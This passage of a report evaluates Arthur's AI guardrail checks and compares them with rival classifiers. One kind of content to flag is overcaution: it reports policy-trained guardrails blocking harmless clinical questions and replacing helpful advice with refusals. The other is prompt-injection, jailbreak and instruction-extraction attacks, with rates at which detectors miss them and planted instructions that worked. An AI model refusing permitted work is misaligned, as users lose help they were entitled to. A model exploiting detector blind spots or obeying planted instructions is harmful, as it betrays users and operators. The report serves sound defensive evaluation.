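A company cannot assume that a long answer with many errors will fail the check, even though the judge has to catch only one of them. WikiBio passages have about eight sentences, of which about six are inaccurate. The June 2023 GPT-3.5 caught 43% of unsupported claims. If it had caught each one independently, it would have flagged 1 − 0.57⁶, or 97%, of the hallucinated responses, but it flagged 62%. Its misses must have clustered, with several errors caught in some responses and none in others.

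The times are also a problem for live use. Even the fastest judge averaged more than a second per response, and GPT-4 took 11 to 16 seconds on WikiBio. If Arthur ran several checks at once, users would have waited longer than these averages.

Newer judges are probably more accurate, and may be faster or cheaper, but Arthur has published no scores for them. It also retrained the check's claim classifier in August 2024, and in August 2025 it changed the format of the judge's answers to improve accuracy, again without publishing new scores.

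### Sensitive data

The sensitive data test used 30 texts for each of four categories: usernames, passwords, job titles and company names. Arthur ran it with the same five judges, with 2, 8 or 14 labelled examples, and with or without a hint. Arthur added hints to Shield in October 2024, so the results probably date from around then or later.

On the Shield edition of the page, Arthur recommended the January 2024 GPT-3.5 with about eight examples and a hint. These are its F1 scores with eight examples:

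| Category | Without a hint | With a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Passwords | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Job titles | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Company names | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The average rises from 0.68 to 0.86. Across all judges and numbers of examples, the hint improved F1 in 58 of 60 comparisons. One exception was the June 2023 GPT-3.5 with 14 password examples, which caught every password with the hint but raised more false alarms, so F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.67. The other was the January 2024 GPT-4 with two company-name examples, where F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.59.

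The hint very likely helps, since it improved nearly every result, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because some of the comparisons used different texts with and without it. For job titles, the recommended judge had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.92 with the hint. In a set of 30 texts, those figures are possible only if 12 texts contained job titles and the judge flagged 16 texts, 11 of them correctly. Without the hint, precision was 0.58 and recall 0.61, which requires 18 or 23 texts with job titles. The username scores do not fit a single set of texts either.

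The evidence for using eight examples is weaker. With a hint, the recommended judge averaged 0.83 with 2 examples, 0.86 with 8 and 0.83 with 14. Different results on one or two texts per category could reverse that order. The recommended setup took a little under half a second and cost about a twentieth of a cent per text. The November 2023 GPT-4 averaged 0.94 with eight examples and a hint but cost about 20 times as much.

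These categories are also simpler than the information the investment firm's rule is meant to protect. Passwords and job titles are recognisable kinds of phrase, but whether an answer breaks the rule about client holdings depends on what it reveals. Arthur has published no test of how well its product enforces that kind of rule.

### PII, speed and volume

Arthur has published no benchmark for PII, either on its current page or in the Shield edition. The only figure it gives is the drop in false positives for names after the May 2026 change. Arthur does not describe the texts used to measure it or say what share of real names the check finds. That share matters because a check that never flagged anything would also have a false-positive rate of 0%. Arthur's *June 2026 Release Notes* (2026) list stricter name checks to reduce false positives further, but give no scores.

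The claims about speed are mostly general. At the open-source launch in March 2025, Arthur promised that the engine would "Instantly analyze model outputs" and called its open-source models "high performance", but gave no measurements of speed or accuracy. Gülen (2025), in *Arthur Engine is like a fire alarm for your AI models*, repeated the promise of instant detection without testing it. According to the README, the free toxicity check takes three seconds, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

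Tatsumi (2025) reported in *January 16, 2025* that Arthur had cut the toxicity check's response time by at least 45% "without compromising accuracy", but he gave no accuracy scores from before and after the change. In August 2026 Arthur reported that changing a default setting had increased throughput, the number of requests a server can handle in a given time, by about 44% on one type of Amazon GPU server. This lowers the cost of running the checks but does not necessarily shorten the wait for any one user.

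Arthur reports a total of over a billion tokens for 2025, but this combines text it "safeguarded" with text it only monitored, so the total does not show how much went through a live guardrail.

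## How do Arthur's checks compare with other guardrails?

Nobody outside Arthur appears to have published a test of Arthur Shield, Arthur Engine or the enterprise version's models. Rival products have had more attention. For example, *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, covers products from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Lakera.

The best available evidence on Arthur is indirect and comes from several researchers' tests of the Protect AI classifier, which the free version uses to detect prompt injection. Their results do not apply to the enterprise version, which has its own model.

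### Prompt injection

The free version's F1 of 0.52 on deepset's injection data appears to come from missed attacks rather than false alarms. In astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, an individual developer ran the same classifier on deepset's 116 test texts and got 100% precision and 36.7% recall, for an F1 of 0.54. Those rates are consistent with catching 22 of 60 attacks and raising no false alarms on 56 harmless texts. Flagging all 116 texts as attacks would have given an F1 of 0.68.

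The developer then trained the classifier further on deepset's data, and its F1 on the test texts rose to 0.89, the same score Arthur reports for the enterprise version. Arthur may not have trained on deepset's data, but a classifier can evidently reach 0.89 through familiarity with the dataset alone. So the enterprise version's lead over the free one could be smaller on other attacks.

A broader comparison in *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) included Protect AI's classifier, both sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2 (Meta's classifier for injection and jailbreaks) and an LLM judge, the open model Qwen2.5-7B. For each one, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of deepset's harmless texts and used the same threshold on every other dataset. The planted attacks are instructions at the end of emails and tables from BIPIA, a Microsoft dataset. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts containing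 words common in attacks.

| | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks caught** | | | | |
| deepset attacks (263) | 45% | 47% | 16% | 69% |
| Jailbreaks (396) | 86% | 99% | 92% | 92% |
| Planted scams and misinformation (60) | 35% | 78% | 10% | 53% |
| Planted instructions that change the task (150) | 31% | 31% | 3% | 20% |
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | | |
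| Emails and tables (778) | 40% | 15% | 3% | 0.1% |
| NotInject prompts (339) | 46% | 19% | 13% | 3% |

Protect AI's classifier did about as well as the larger Prompt Guard 2 on deepset's attacks, but it raised far more false alarms on the other harmless texts. Its threshold in this test was 0.028. Classifiers with two categories normally use 0.5, and if Arthur does too, its customers should see fewer false alarms than the table shows but miss more attacks. Arthur's lack of a threshold setting matters less than it might seem, because the classifier caught under half of deepset's attacks even at 0.028.

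The classifier did worse on planted instructions. It flagged 40% of the harmless emails and tables but only 31% to 35% of those containing an attack, which is no better than chance. This could be partly because Biswas cut every text to 512 tokens, which would have removed an instruction at the end of a long document. Arthur's overlapping windows avoid that problem. But the cut cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier also gave planted instructions low scores in a separate test where the surrounding text was at most 600 characters long.

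Many of the missed attacks worked. Biswas gave the documents to two small Qwen models to summarise, and the planted instructions worked 41% of the time on one and 43% on the other. Protect AI's classifier had missed about two-thirds of the instructions that worked.

Mozilla.ai, a company set up by the Mozilla Foundation, also used BIPIA and found much the same weakness. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Protect AI's classifier caught 58% of attacks in emails and 4% of attacks in tables. PIGuard, a free classifier with the same base model, caught 96% and 94%. Mozilla.ai describes PIGuard as permissive enough to let harmless prompts through, but judging by Mozilla.ai's precision figures, both classifiers wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts. Those texts were ordinary prompts, not emails or tables, so a classifier could have scored well by reacting to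 the format instead of the attack. Biswas's test is fairer in this respect because its harmless texts and attacks came from the same kinds of document.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) report the lowest recall, in *PromptShield*. They tested six detectors on about 24,000 texts, where the attacks were instructions added to the data that an application passes to its model. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, Protect AI's classifier caught 2% of the attacks, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 13%, and InjecGuard, PIGuard's predecessor, caught 20%. The researchers' own detector caught 43% when built on the same base model as Protect AI's, and 95% when built on a much larger one. Training on similar attacks gave it an advantage, but the 43% suggests that training data explains much of Protect AI's low score. Protect AI's usual threshold is lower, so Arthur's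 customers would probably see recall above 2% and a false-positive rate above 1%.

The classifier works better on attacks that users type themselves. In Biswas's test, it caught 86% of jailbreaks and flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in the same dataset, though the jailbreaks were public and probably resemble its training data. The result is still better than its maker promises. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* warns that the classifier "does not detect jailbreak attacks". Protect AI also warns that it does not handle prompts in languages other than English, which matters for Arthur customers with users abroad.

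*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested three tools on attempts to make a model reveal its instructions. LLM Guard, Protect AI's toolkit, caught every attempt but also had the highest false-positive rate of the three.

Meta's figures favour Prompt Guard 2 more strongly than the independent ones do. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports a test on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents come across planted attacks. When each detector was set to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 stopped 81% of attacks and Protect AI's classifier stopped 22%. Biswas found a similar gap for planted scams but none for instructions that change the task. The first Prompt Guard gives another reason to treat Meta's figures with caution, because Meta reported 71% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, while Jacob and colleagues measured 13% on their own data.

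Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields, unlike Arthur's rule, accepts documents separately from the user's prompt. Mozilla.ai's page *Azure Prompt Shields* has no benchmark results, so there is little basis for ranking the product against Protect AI's classifier. Determined attackers can evade such classifiers, whichever company makes them.

Protect AI's classifier is also unlikely to improve. The LLM Guard toolkit used it to scan for injections, and Cankurt's *LLM Guard* lists both the toolkit and its models as no longer maintained. Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived* dates the archiving to 9 July 2026, after Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI. Ben's company, Grepture, sells an alternative, so it has an interest in making the change sound urgent. The classifier still works, but nobody is retraining it on new attacks, so Arthur will need to replace it or retrain it for the free version to keep up.

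### Why the scores do not form a ranking

Mozilla.ai also publishes test results for individual classifiers, including *Deepset*, *Jasper*, *PIGuard* and *Prompt Guard 2*. It ran all four with the same software and left each at its normal threshold. Gandalf is a set of attacks from a game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. An asterisk marks a score where Mozilla.ai warns that the classifier's training data may overlap with the test.

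| Classifier | F1 on deepset's data | NotInject prompts wrongly flagged | Gandalf attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 0.99* | 71% | 88% |
| Jasper | 0.98* | 84% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 0.80 | 8%* | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.24 | 3% | 97% |

Deepset's classifier ranks first on Deepset's own data and last on Gandalf, and it flags most of the harmless NotInject prompts. A buyer who saw only the first column would choose one of the two classifiers with the most false alarms. The NotInject rates all fit a sample of 95 prompts, so Mozilla.ai probably used only part of that set. Even with a sample that small, the gap between 3% and 71% is far too large to be due to chance.

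Thresholds can change the results as much as datasets do. Prompt Guard 2's F1 of 0.24 is consistent with catching 8 of 60 attacks, or 13%, with no false alarms. Biswas ran the same classifier at a much lower threshold of 0.004, and it caught 47% of deepset's attacks. Its false-positive rate on NotInject was also higher, at 19% instead of 3%. The two tests used somewhat different samples, but most of the difference probably comes from the threshold.

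Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticise vendors who tune the threshold separately for each dataset or do not disclose it. A live product cannot do this because it does not know which dataset the next prompt will resemble. If a classifier scores best with a threshold of 0.2 on one test and 0.9 on another, a customer cannot get both scores with one setting. Goehausen and Sousa chose one threshold for 16 datasets, limiting false positives to 1%. To compare their detector with a rival, they reset their detector's threshold to match the rival's published false-positive rate. They were testing their own company's product, and they acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the test texts slightly inflates its score in those comparisons.

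The share of attacks also varies from test to test. About 73% of the texts that Goehausen and Sousa used were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.84 on them. The same detector would score 0.68 on deepset's texts.

In *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai treats two scores as comparable only if they share the dataset version, the meaning of the labels, the measure, the threshold policy and the testing software. By that standard, Arthur's published injection scores can't be compared with any of the results above. Protect AI's classifier can still be compared with its rivals within a single test, and it performs worse in most of those comparisons.

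### Harmful requests

Arthur's free toxicity rule checks for abusive language and swearing. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian are language models trained to judge text against a written safety policy, with categories such as weapons or self-harm. They can therefore flag a dangerous request even if it is politely worded.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on 1,100 dangerous medical questions, many worded as a clinician or student might ask them, and 1,000 harmless clinical ones. The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts of blocked questions, because two of its published rates do not match those counts.

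| Guardrail | Dangerous questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% |

The three policy-trained models flagged nearly all the questions they should have, but their false alarms included a question about controlling breathing distress in palliative care. Li and colleagues did not test a toxicity classifier like Arthur's, so we don't know how much worse it would do, but these questions contain little of the abusive language it is meant to detect.

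Blocking also removes helpful answers when the model behind the guardrail is already careful. Without a guardrail, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the dangerous questions. Llama Guard cut this to 0.1%, but the score for safe and helpful answers fell from 96 to 1 out of 100, because a refusal replaced advice such as where to seek help. An Arthur customer who withholds every answer that fails a check would face the same problem.

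Policy-trained models do much less well on some other tests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), written by the makers of a competing guardrail, tested several of these models. The small Llama Guard 3 that blocked 98.6% of the medical questions caught only 49% of the risky prompts in a test called S-Eval. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 43%, and the newer Llama Guard 4 caught 36%. Rules from a specific law are harder still. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails on texts about 27 kinds of requirement in the EU's AI Act, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails averaged an F1 of 0.28. The small Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.50 and stayed between 0.47 and 0.55 on every requirement, as random guessing would if half the texts broke the rules.

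The HiveTraceGuard-Pro comparison also included Toxic-Chat, one of the sources for Arthur's toxicity test set. Llama Guard 3 (8B) scored 0.30 on it and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.26, far below Shield's 0.94 on Arthur's mixed set. These scores don't compare the products fairly, because Arthur's set includes other texts and Toxic-Chat may count rude messages as toxic even when they break no rule in Meta's policy. A company worried about insults could reasonably keep Arthur's toxicity rule, but should probably add a policy-trained model if it is worried about dangerous requests.

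Llama Guard 3 can be fast, with a median check time of 63 milliseconds for the 8B version and 21 milliseconds for the small one. Arthur reports three seconds for its free toxicity check, though different hardware probably accounts for much of the gap.

### Hallucination and personal information

The main alternative to Arthur's claim-by-claim LLM judge is a groundedness detector, a model trained on labelled examples to find statements in an answer that the context provided does not support. A company can run a small detector on its own computers, which keeps the text private and avoids the wait for an outside model. An LLM judge can explain its verdict, and the customer can replace it when a better language model appears. Arthur's published tests compare OpenAI judges only with one another, so they don't show which approach is more accurate.

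Granite Guardian checks for hallucinations as well as harmful content. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, versions of it took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a leaderboard run outside IBM. The ranking also covers harmful content and jailbreaks, so a high rank is weak evidence of how well Granite Guardian detects hallucinations.

Customers who host a small judge for privacy should check its consistency by running the same answers through Arthur's rule several times. Mozilla.ai ran FlowJudge, a small open judge model, three times on the same set of function calls, the instructions an agent sends to a tool. F1 was 0.5 each time, but the runs often disagreed about individual calls, with agreement of only about 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. FlowJudge's developers had not trained it for this task, and a judge may be steadier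 when it compares a claim with a source.

Arthur's PII rule is much like those of other guardrails. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and the open-source toolkit Guardrails AI can both use Presidio and GLiNER, which Arthur's rule also uses. Results will depend mostly on which types of PII a company switches on and how it treats uncertain matches. Developers who use Presidio directly can set a minimum confidence score, which Arthur's rule no longer allows.

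### The products side by side

"Open weights" in this table means anyone can download the detection model. The last column lists tests by people outside the company that makes the product, including some by makers of rival guardrails.

| Product | What it checks | Method | Open weights | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Engine, free version | Injection, toxicity, PII, hallucination, sensitive data, custom patterns | Small classifiers, patterns, LLM judge | Yes, for injection and toxicity | Injection classifier only: Biswas; Jacob and colleagues |
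| Arthur Engine, enterprise version | The same | Arthur's own models for some checks | No | None found |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Injection, jailbreaks | Small classifier | Yes | Biswas; Mozilla.ai |
| PIGuard | Injection | Small classifier | Yes | Mozilla.ai |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Harmful content | Policy-trained language model | Yes | Li and colleagues (version 3); *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
| ShieldGemma | Harmful content | Policy-trained language model | Yes | Li and colleagues; Wavestone |
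| Granite Guardian | Harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucination | Policy-trained language model | Yes | Li and colleagues; GuardBench |
| Azure Prompt Shields | Injection in prompts and documents | Hosted service | No | Evasion only |
| Lakera Guard | Injection, jailbreaks, harmful content, PII | Hosted service | No | Wavestone |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Harmful content, banned topics, PII, hallucination | Hosted service | No | *Poly-Guard*; Wavestone |
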